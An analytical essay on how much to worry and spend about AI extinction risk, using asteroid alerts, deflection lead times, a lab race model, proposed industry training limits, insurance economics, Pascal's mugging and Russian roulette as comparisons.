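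Astronomers and space agencies had already agreed what to do at each level of risk.

| Threshold | Agreed response | What happened with 2024 YR4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of impact above 1% | Notify the United Nations | Notice sent on 29 January 2025 |
| Chance above 1% and size above 50 metres | Space agencies consider what they could do | They judged it too early for immediate action |
| Chance above 10% | Notify again, so that planning on the ground can begin | Never reached |
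| Chance back below 1% | Give the all-clear | Reached on 20 February 2025 |

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, sent the first notice once the three centres agreed that the chance had passed 1%. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs then informed every member state. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, no asteroid had met the criteria since the UN adopted a resolution on the subject in 2015. Any decision about a space mission would have started with SMPAG, a group of 20 space agencies, which concluded that it should keep watching, according to its *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*. The rules for later notices come from IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*, held in early February.

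The chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% two days later. It ended at 0.004% by NASA's calculation. WorldAtlas explains that a risk can rise before it collapses because early observations leave a wide range of possible paths. As the range narrows, the Earth takes up a larger share of it, until the range no longer includes the Earth. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If new data shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course.

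The fact that the estimated chance of impact had risen was no reason to expect it to keep rising. If astronomers could predict that tomorrow's estimate would be higher, they should already have raised today's. When the estimate was 1.3%, the probability that it would ever reach 10% was therefore at most 13%, because anything higher would have pushed the average of the possible later estimates above 1.3%.

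By the time the scare ended, at least 63 observatories, some of them small private telescopes, had published over 500 observations. Astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to narrow their estimate of the asteroid's size to about 60 metres. They also found that it might hit the Moon instead, and by mid-2025 they put the chance at about 4%. IAWN (2026) recorded that astronomers would use the Webb telescope to observe it again in February 2026, and concluded that impacts anywhere other than Earth need no formal alert.

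### How much warning a deflection needs

If the chance had kept rising, a spacecraft might have been able to push the asteroid aside. NASA tested the method on 26 September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft called DART, weighing a little under 600 kilograms, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, and neither was a threat to Earth. The crash shortened each orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success.

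The change in speed was only about 2.7 millimetres per second, so a deflection like this has to come early. An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to move about 6,400 kilometres to one side to miss. If we ignore the details of orbital motion, a push must change its speed by 2 centimetres per second ten years before impact, 20 centimetres per second one year before, or about 2.4 metres per second one month before. An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 has perhaps a sixteenth of the mass of Dimorphos, so the same crash might change its speed by about 4 centimetres per second. That would be enough if the crash happened five years before the asteroid was due to hit Earth, provided that the asteroid didn't break up.

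Large comets are much harder to divert. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On "Don't Look Up"* includes an analysis by John Schilling, a reader who had given a conference talk on the subject. He thinks that with a year's warning or less, we could do nothing about anything big enough to be a real problem. With two years, the United States could probably divert a comet up to 2 kilometres across. With five, a global effort could reasonably hope to divert a 10-kilometre one, about the size of the object that killed the dinosaurs.

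Schilling also did the calculation for the comet in the film, which is 9 kilometres across and arrives six months after its discovery. If nuclear warheads could appear beside it on the day it was discovered, about 200 of the most powerful in the American arsenal would be enough. But it would take perhaps three months to build the rockets and two months to fly them there. With only one month left by then, the job would need at least 1,100 warheads and about 1,100 launches of one of the world's most powerful rockets.

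These figures support and slightly strengthen Russell's claim about lead time. When warning is short, the only preparations that help are those people made before anyone saw the comet. NASA flew DART with no dangerous asteroid in sight. The equivalent for AI would be to work out, before there is proof that any training run is dangerous, how to monitor and halt one that is.

### When half the astronomers disagree

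In Tegmark's analogy, half of astronomers give the asteroid at least a 10% chance and half give it less. Real astronomers don't split this way. The three centres' first estimates for 2024 YR4 were within 20% of each other, because they worked from the same observations and the same laws of motion. If half of them had said 10% and the rest zero, they would have looked for the mistake. AI researchers have no comparable shared method for estimating AI risk.

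The lack of a method doesn't make a 10% chance of extinction acceptable, but it affects what to do first. The space agencies could keep watching 2024 YR4 because watching took few resources and was likely to settle the question before a spacecraft had to leave. Waiting for better data is less attractive with AI, since neither a repeated survey nor months of debate between forecasters brought agreement. Building a superintelligence and observing what it does would settle the question best, but that is what the worried researchers want to avoid.

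It wasn't foolish to point telescopes at 2024 YR4, though a sceptic might take the asteroid as a lesson about false alarms. Most asteroid alarms come to nothing, and if 3.1% was the right estimate, about 97 in 100 such alarms should. Similarly, if a 10% estimate for AI catastrophe were correct, the most likely outcome would still be no catastrophe, and that outcome wouldn't show that the warning had been foolish.

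The comparison can also work without Tegmark's 10%. By Schilling's figures, the chance that a 10-kilometre comet will hit Earth is about one in 100 million a year, or one in a million per century. If the risk of extinction from AI this century were only 0.1%, it would still be a thousand times greater than the risk of such an impact. Anyone who thinks governments are right to look out for giant comets should therefore be willing to spend something on AI safety. They could reply that the telescopes are worth their cost because they find smaller, more common objects, which is largely true. They would then need to say whether they would stop looking for giant comets to save a little money.

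### A danger that people build

Unlike an asteroid, superintelligence will arrive only if people build it, which in principle makes the danger from AI much easier to prevent. Nobody has to invent a rocket or collect 1,100 warheads, because the companies could stop building it. Russell's worry about lead time mostly no longer applies either, since stopping takes far less time than building a defence.

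But being able to stop makes people safer only if they stop in time. Tegmark writes that humanity is racing toward a cliff and still has time to slow down. A driver in that position who keeps accelerating will eventually lose the chance to stop.

AI's builders also have a stronger duty because, unlike an asteroid, AI is made by people. Most people think it is worse to cause a disaster than to fail to prevent one. A company that knowingly creates a 10% risk of extinction is more like someone who steers an asteroid toward Earth to mine its metals than an astronomer who does nothing. If we would spend billions to remove a danger that nobody caused, we should try at least as hard to avoid creating one. This difference therefore strengthens Tegmark's argument, even when it is raised as an objection.

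The metals complicate the analogy, though, because nobody gains from an ordinary asteroid. In *Don't Look Up*, some characters oppose deflecting the comet because its metals are valuable, and Tegmark compares them with people who oppose efforts to prevent superintelligence because of its benefits. He replies that the benefits will come only if it is aligned, and Russell makes much the same argument. That is a good answer to someone who forgets the risk, but not to someone who has considered it and expects superintelligence to turn out well nine times in ten. For that person, the break-even probability of catastrophe is zero for an ordinary asteroid and higher for AI. Tegmark partly accepts this, since he wants to steer AI "in a safer direction" and hopes for enormous benefits from an aligned superintelligence.

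Competition makes an AI disaster harder to prevent than an asteroid impact. One capable country can deflect an asteroid for everyone. Economists call this a best-shot problem, because the result depends on the best single effort. Schilling thinks the United States has more than half of the relevant capacity, and that the difficulty of coordinating with other countries would cancel most of the benefit of their help. Holding back AI is instead a weakest-link problem, because one company that carries on can undo everyone else's restraint. Tegmark writes that "no player can pause alone". In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), Russell recalls that the head of one of the biggest AI companies was frightened of the consequences but could not slow down, because rivals would overtake the company.

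An example with invented numbers shows why frightened people might keep building superintelligence. Suppose there are two labs, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If nothing goes wrong, a lab that builds superintelligence alone gains 20, and if both build it, each gains 10. In the lower-risk case, the chance of catastrophe is 8% if one lab builds it and 10% if both do. In the higher-risk case, the chances are 30% and 35%.

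| What this lab does | What the rival does | Expected result for this lab, lower risk | Expected result for this lab, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Holds back | +10.4 | −16 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −28.5 |
| Holds back | Builds | −8 | −30 |

In the lower-risk case, each lab does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. Both therefore build and end up at −1, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if they both stopped. An agreement to stop will hold only if there is a penalty for breaking it, because each lab would gain by cheating.

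In the higher-risk case, a lab builds only because it fears that its rival will. Tegmark seems to have this situation in mind when he calls the competition with China a "suicide race" that only the machine can win. If he is right, an agreement needs convincing proof that the others have stopped, and may need little else. If the builders think the risk is lower, or care less about what happens to everyone else, proof won't be enough.

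### A limit without a number

The leading AI companies spent the last weeks of 2026 discussing an agreement of this kind. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He wanted to base the limits on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next fragment of text. A model's loss is the logarithm of that number.

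The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99, or 2.7 options, at the time of GPT-3.5. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, or 2.1 options. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about two options, but does not know what they will be.

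On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want labs to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that they argue cautious labs will fall behind without shared rules. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". So a company can pause alone for a while, contrary to Tegmark's slogan, but it loses ground to competitors. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They also argued that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

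Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But loss describes a model only as it is at the end of the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers teach it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. The Rupture Brief cites two OpenAI models from Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

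Unlike an asteroid, which cannot change its path to stay below a 1% threshold, a company can adjust its training to stay below a limit on loss. A measure used to constrain AI companies therefore has to keep working after they start planning around it.

The labs' figures aren't comparable either, because each lab tests its models on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic divides text into many more fragments per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the page into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,400, their losses per fragment are 0.7 and 0.5, and the second looks much closer to any limit. A naive comparison would therefore count against Anthropic, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to dislike it. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement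 learning is sound regardless of that interest.

A common test set and a measure of loss per word would remove much of this problem. The openness of astronomy would be harder to reproduce. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason if speed is dangerous, but it means outsiders can't check the calculation in the way that three centres checked the one for 2024 YR4. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world can't see what goes on inside AI labs. The company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

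Governments have agreed on less than the companies are discussing. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, in which developers promise to have ways to shut down their models, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers also want to share warnings about serious incidents and build a common framework for evaluating models. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and says others may still join. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

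The Paris Call sets no common limit on risk, so it has no equivalent of the astronomers' 1%. A signer could comply with all of it and still train a model that another signer considers intolerably dangerous. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

The asteroid rules don't compel anyone to do much either. When the chance of impact passes 1%, astronomers send a notice and space agencies hold a meeting. IAWN dates from 2013 and has never had to ask a government or a company to give up anything valuable, whereas a limit on AI would require that as soon as the first lab reached it. A real deflection could strain cooperation even on asteroids, because a push that was too weak would move the point of impact from one country to another.

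## Buying insurance against a loss that may not come

People insure their houses even though the yearly chance of a house fire is only about 1 in 300, and nobody calls them pessimists for it. In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, used the example of insurance to argue for spending more on preventing human extinction. In his lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), he said that individuals insure against car accidents, burglary and death, but that on dangers to the whole species "societies still rely too heavily on luck".

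The Stanford economist Charles Jones takes the same view of AI. Gilson (2026) reports his remark that even a 1% probability of disaster justifies economically large measures, so nobody has to think it 90% likely before wanting to act.

Leigh and Jones use house insurance to answer the excuse that only people who expect a catastrophe have a reason to pay to avoid one. People insure houses they don't expect to burn down, so the excuse fails whatever the differences between AI and a fire. But homeowners also have to decide how much to pay, and they know what they are getting for their money. With AI, it is much harder to know how much to spend and what the spending would buy.

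### Why a losing bet can be a good buy

Insurance buyers lose money on average, because the company pays its staff and shareholders out of the premiums. Suppose a homeowner has $400,000, including a $300,000 house that has a 0.3% chance of being destroyed by fire each year. The expected loss is $900 a year. If the insurer charges $1,200 a year, its customers as a group get back three quarters of what they pay.

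Someone neutral about risk would refuse to pay more than $900. Most people would pay more, because a dollar matters more to them when they have few. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives a value to each level of wealth. A common choice is the logarithm, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so that going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $200,000 to $400,000. The highest premium P that such an owner would accept makes being insured exactly as good as taking the chance:

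ln(400,000 − P) = 0.997 × ln(400,000) + 0.003 × ln(100,000)

The owner would pay up to about $1,660 for the insurance, so both the owner and the insurer gain at a premium of $1,200. Economists use the term "risk aversion" for this willingness to pay more than the expected loss.

Risk aversion has almost no effect on the highest acceptable premium for a small loss, but a large effect when the loss would take nearly everything a person has. If the same owner has a 10% chance of breaking a $300 phone, the expected loss is $30 and the highest acceptable premium is $30.01. If the fire would leave the owner with only $1,000, the highest acceptable premium would be about $7,100, nearly six times the expected loss. If the fire would leave nothing, the formula gives an implausible result. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula implies that the owner should give up almost any amount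 to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. People don't behave this way, and the same problem arises when the possible loss is extinction.

An argument for AI safety doesn't need to assume risk aversion. Even someone who would never buy insurance can use the expected-loss formula to justify a precaution against an unlikely danger.

### A policy nobody could claim on

Home insurance gives the owner money after a fire, when they need it most, but doesn't prevent the fire. After human extinction, there would be no one to receive a payout and nothing to buy with it, so insurance against extinction would have no value to the buyer.

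Insuring against a loss is easy to confuse with paying to make the loss less likely. Klement, who writes an investment newsletter, compares Jones's work to life insurance, in which a $10 million policy against a 1% risk of dying over ten years costs $10,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, but the policy doesn't change the holder's risk of dying, and Jones asks what people would pay to reduce that risk.

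Apocalypse insurance avoids the problem of dead claimants by having AI companies pay the people whose lives they put at risk. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* considers letting a company pay with a share of the value its technology captures, which people would receive if things went well. A reader pointed out a loophole: OpenAI could announce that it will keep 10% of the universe, then "pay" by keeping only 9%. The 1% it gives up is worth far more than $100 billion, but OpenAI never owned it.

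Insurers' methods for estimating losses may be more useful for AI risk than the policies they sell. US law requires insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, quoted in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Each insurer must work out what it would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write equally detailed stories of AI disasters, while separate underwriters estimate how probable and how costly each would be. Carpenter's later article, *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (2026), calls on the federal government to run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks.

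Insurance would probably work best for disasters that leave most people alive, such as an attack on a power grid. An insurer knows which buildings it covers in Atlanta, but Carpenter and colleagues admit that nobody can list all the AI events that need a price. They argue that detailed stories can also reduce exaggerated fears, since a vague catastrophe may look less likely once somebody spells out each step.

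### Fire insurance and new wiring

If an AI disaster would leave nobody to collect on the policy, preventing a fire is a better comparison than insuring against one. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two things people can do besides buying insurance: self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, as a sprinkler does, and self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, as new wiring does. Alignment research is self-protection against an AI disaster, while food stocks and spare vaccine factories would be self-insurance and would help only if somebody survived to use them.

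Someone who hates risk has an extra reason to buy a sprinkler, because it helps when the owner is poorest, after a fire. New wiring makes a fire less likely, but if one breaks out anyway, the owner has lost both the house and the price of the wiring. Ehrlich and Becker saw that people who enjoy risk may have as much reason to buy this kind of protection as people who avoid it, and in 1985 Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed that a more risk-averse person may even spend less on it.

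| Effect of the new wiring | Most that a risk-neutral owner would pay | Most that an owner with logarithmic utility would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fire falls from 0.3% to 0.2% | $300 | about $550 |
| Chance of fire falls from 60% to 50% | $30,000 | about $20,200 |

In the second row, the house still has a 50% chance of burning, and spending $30,000 would leave the owner with $70,000 instead of $100,000. That is a lot to spend for someone who is mainly afraid of being poor.

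Money spent on prevention is gone if the disaster happens anyway, which gives risk-averse people a reason to hold back. That reason has little force when the disaster is extinction, since nobody would be left to miss the money. It matters more for disasters that people survive, because they would need whatever they had not already spent. Risk aversion alone therefore doesn't show that people should spend more on AI safety. The case for prevention has to rest mainly on how much it lowers the risk.

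### One house and no street

An insurer can promise to replace a house because it covers so many of them. With 100,000 houses like the one above, it expects 300 fires a year, and in about 95 years out of 100 the number will be between 265 and 335. It collects $120 million in premiums and usually pays out around $90 million. The calculation depends on the fires being independent. A hurricane that could flatten every insured house is much harder to insure against, and an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be harder still, because there would be nobody outside humanity to share the loss.

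People disagree about whether this ruins the analogy. In one online argument about charity, one person asked whether it would be irrational for a healthy 30-year-old with less than a 0.1% chance of dying to buy cheap life insurance for their family. An opponent replied that an insurer can predict the rate of deaths across millions of customers, while humanity faces a single gamble. The first person answered that the question was about the customer, who can also die only once.

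Pooling risk across many customers explains how a company can afford to sell an insurance policy, but a family wants the policy because of what a loss would do to them. The owner of the only house on an island has no one to pool risk with, but would still have good reason to replace dangerous wiring.

The opponent then made a better argument, that insurance makes sense because money becomes less valuable the more of it a person has, but the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. The opponent concluded that saving one life for certain is better than an action with a 99.9% chance of achieving nothing. The premise is reasonable, but it supports the opposite conclusion if the stakes are large enough. If every life counts equally, a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 lives is worth as much as saving ten for certain. Somebody who still prefers to save the one is being risk-averse about lives,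 and the usual reason for risk aversion is diminishing value, which the opponent had just said doesn't apply to lives.

Another reply in the same exchange was that humanity can pool its efforts even though it can't pool the danger. If a thousand safety projects each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one works. The opponent objected that the effect of each project is still a guess. The projects also may not be independent, since teams that share a mistaken idea about how AI works could all fail together.

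### What Jones would spend

Jones (2025) tries to calculate the right amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The example suggests only that people will give up a lot to avoid a small chance of death, and Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

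The calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which US government agencies put at about $10 million. This figure measures what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million and, on average, prevent one death. By the same reasoning, removing a 1% risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, which is about $85,000. But removing the risk protects all the remaining years of a life, so people could spread the payments over ten to twenty years, at roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

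That is the value of removing the whole risk, which may be impossible however much people spend. Jones therefore builds a model in which people choose how much of their income to spend on safety during a dangerous period, which lasts ten years in the main version. Humanity then either dies out or carries on. Every dollar spent on safety reduces what people can enjoy now but improves their chance of having a future. They should stop spending when another dollar would take away more enjoyment than the extra safety is worth. The main version leaves out the value of future generations.

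The crucial assumption is how well the money works. Jones supposes that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and that spending can remove at most half of it. One year's GDP would remove half of this removable part, a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. If people spend a share s of GDP every year for ten years, then

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10 × s)

Jones finds that the best share is 15.8%, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

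| Assumptions | Best share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

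He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, and the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. In a third of the runs it was zero, because either the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. Under the main version's other assumptions, a risk of 0.1% is low enough to make the best share zero.

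### A decade of payments

These shares look too high by Jones's own reasoning. At $10 million a life, removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. In the model, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year to remove only a third of the risk. Over the decade, that comes to about $134,000 a person for a reduction worth about $33,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. In the model, a life is worth 180 years of consumption, but ten years of sacrifice count as only one. If all ten years are counted and everything else stays the same, the best amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%, and at a 10% risk the best amount is 15.8% of GDP.

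A smaller programme, spending 1% of GDP for ten years, would cost each American about $8,500. Under the main assumptions, it would lower a 1% risk by about 0.033 percentage points, a benefit worth about $3,300. If the risk is 10%, the reduction would be ten times as large and worth about $33,000.

So the recommendation depends heavily on the probability of disaster. Homeowners don't need to expect a fire to buy insurance, but they do need some idea of whether the chance is 1 in 300 or 1 in 300,000. On these assumptions, the median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys, who put the probability at 5% or 10%, would have reason to support very large spending, and the median superforecaster, who put it at 0.38%, would not. The comparison is approximate because none of these estimates is for the next ten years.

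The effectiveness of the spending matters just as much, and Jones's figures for it are guesses. In his formula, the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the three-hundredth, because it takes a year's GDP to use up half of the opportunities. In reality, the first billion would probably do much more good, because it could pay for the most promising experiments and the best researchers. By contrast, $310 billion is enough to pay 310,000 people $1 million each, and far fewer people than that know how to do the work. Spending $1 billion a year for ten years would cost each American about $29. At $10 million a life, that would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by only 3 in a million. The case for spending billions is therefore much stronger than the case for spending trillions.

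Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called the paper "admirably bold" but doubted the comparison with the pandemic. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he points out that COVID-19 killed identifiable people and that the costs of fighting it were clear, while it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. He also questions whether one can separate spending on safety from slowing AI down, since most of the proposals he considers would affect how companies develop it. If he is right, investing in safety also means giving up some of AI's benefits, a loss that Jones's model leaves out.

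Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Jones adds up what people would pay to save their own lives. Anyone who thinks extinction would be worse than eight billion separate deaths has a reason to spend more than Jones recommends.

Even people who would gladly pay their share have little reason to do it alone, since one person's $29 makes no difference they would notice. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, describes the same problem with ordinary fires. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next to it, but its owner gets no reward for that and so tends to spend too little on fire resistance. An insurer covering the whole street would have a reason to pay for it. Only governments are in a similar position on AI safety, and Leigh notes that each can hope another will pay. Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI companies use and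 spending the revenue on safety research.

### When the chance becomes too small

If a 1% risk can justify large sums, people may wonder whether a far smaller risk can too. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* contrasts the finite loss from too much caution with the "near-infinite loss" from too little. The post's conclusion is moderate, supporting both AI innovation and safety measures. But a literally infinite loss would justify any finite sacrifice to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. Logarithmic utility similarly implied that the homeowner should give up nearly everything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin.

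Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough that the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet's contents. Anyone who decides only by multiplying the probability of a reward by its size would have to hand over the wallet, and do the same for anyone else who promised enough.

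Concern about AI doesn't have to work like this. Ten percent is an ordinary probability, about the chance of rain on a day when cautious people take an umbrella. One percent is ordinary too, and surgeons and engineers regularly act on much smaller risks.

Jones's method also protects against the mugger, because it puts a fixed value on each life. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth one cent to each American, or about $3.4 million for the whole country. A reduction a thousand times smaller is worth a thousandth as much. The recommended spending shrinks in proportion to the probability, and the argument doesn't suddenly fail at any point.

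Pascal's mugging becomes a problem when the stakes can grow without limit. Leigh mentions an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. About 100 billion people have been born, so that would mean 10^29 future people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then save a billion lives in expectation, and a government that acted on this calculation might let hundreds of millions of living people die to get that reduction.

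In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reject longtermism as a basis for public policy. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have argued that governments should do more to prevent catastrophes. But one of their main arguments also implies that governments should reduce the risk even if it requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and democracies can't act on that. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on prevention than governments do now.

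A high risk of extinction doesn't completely remove the problem, because a precaution's value depends on how much it lowers the risk. Someone may put the danger at 10% and still doubt that their own work would make any difference. Gowers calculates that a reduction of 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, but this is for what mathematicians might achieve together. If a thousand of them shared the credit equally, each would lower the risk by one in a million and save about 8,200 lives in expectation. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute that Gowers advises, admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, but thinks the problem needs everyone who can help.

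A one-in-a-million chance is small, but unlike the chances in Pascal's mugging, it can be worked out as one contributor's share of a joint effort whose effect people can discuss, much as a voter's influence is a share of an election result. Nobody could defend a figure of one in 10^20 this way. An effect that small could just as easily be negative, which leaves no net chance of benefit to multiply by the size of the loss. It is therefore reasonable to stop at the point where people can no longer give any evidence that the precaution helps more than it harms.

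### Precautions that start fires

According to the precautionary principle, people should act against a serious danger without waiting for proof. Its strongest form would prohibit any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version prohibits everything, including the precautions. For example, a country that closes its nuclear power stations to be safe may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people.

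Precautions against AI carry risks of their own. A company that pauses may let a less careful rival take the lead. A government agency strong enough to stop every AI project in the world could abuse its power. Patients waiting for a cure may die because of the delay. Money spent on precautions could also have saved lives elsewhere. If other safety measures can save a life for $10 million, spending $310 billion a year on them would save 31,000 people a year.

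Sunstein makes a good objection to the rule that people should always take the precaution, but it doesn't refute Jones's approach or the expected-loss formula, which can include dangers on both sides. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from a company's own AI by two percentage points but raises the chance of one from a rival's by one and a half. The net reduction in risk is then only half a point. Sunstein later argued in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) that it can sometimes be sensible to focus on the worst case when that case would be a catastrophe and nobody can state the odds.

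Paying an insurance premium can't start a fire, so the insurance analogy hides the risk that a precaution will make matters worse. An electrician who replaces a house's wiring to prevent a fire could cause one. Homeowners still hire electricians, but they check the work, and they would be foolish to accept a dangerous repair just because fires are terrible. Some AI precautions, such as testing a model before release or protecting it from theft, could make matters worse in fairly few ways. A pause by a single careful company could do so in more ways, and its supporters need to show that rivals wouldn't simply take the company's place.

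## Russian roulette and risky surgery

A homeowner who puts off replacing dangerous wiring mostly endangers their own household. Critics accuse AI companies of endangering everybody, and some compare this to Russian roulette, in which a player loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at their own head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is one in six, or about 17%, and a survivor gains nothing except any winnings.

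In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber". Five rounds in a six-chamber gun would mean a risk of 83%. In their view, people could control a superintelligence only if they could explain and predict its choices, and nobody could do that for a machine so much more intelligent than its makers. This seems too quick, because a patient who can't predict what a good doctor will prescribe can still reasonably expect to benefit. But the patient relies on the doctor's training and record, and a new superintelligence would have no record.

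Stuart Russell's version doesn't depend on such a high figure. *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes his April 2024 complaint that private entities were playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain". In February 2026 he blamed governments for allowing it, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. In an interview summarised in StationLM's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, he compared the companies to intruders who put a gun to our children's heads without permission.

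A roulette player chooses to play, just as a passenger chooses to board a plane. But in Russell's version, the person with the gun points it at somebody else, who has a serious complaint even if the chamber is empty. The gunman can't defend himself by saying that he is willing to run the same risk. By the same reasoning, a company can't excuse gambling with everyone's lives on the grounds that its own staff would die too.

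The Russian roulette analogy doesn't show that imposing a risk on others is always wrong. Each year, drivers in the United States kill roughly one pedestrian for every 30,000 drivers, and nobody asks pedestrians to consent to that risk. Most people accept it because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected governments set the rules. Whether AI is more like driving or roulette depends on how large the risk is and what people get in return.

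### Pulling the trigger again

A company that launches one powerful system will probably launch another. If each of 20 launches has an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The total risk is about 18%, slightly more than in one round of Russian roulette. Keeping the total to 1% would require a risk of about 0.05% per launch.

The important assumption is that the risks are independent, as when a player spins the cylinder before every shot. Suppose instead that all 20 systems rely on the same alignment method, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that would make the first launch fatal. If people survive the first launch, the other 19 are safe, and the total risk is 1%. But later systems will be more capable, and a method that works on one may fail on the next. If the risk starts at 1% and grows by a tenth with each launch,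 the total is about 44%.

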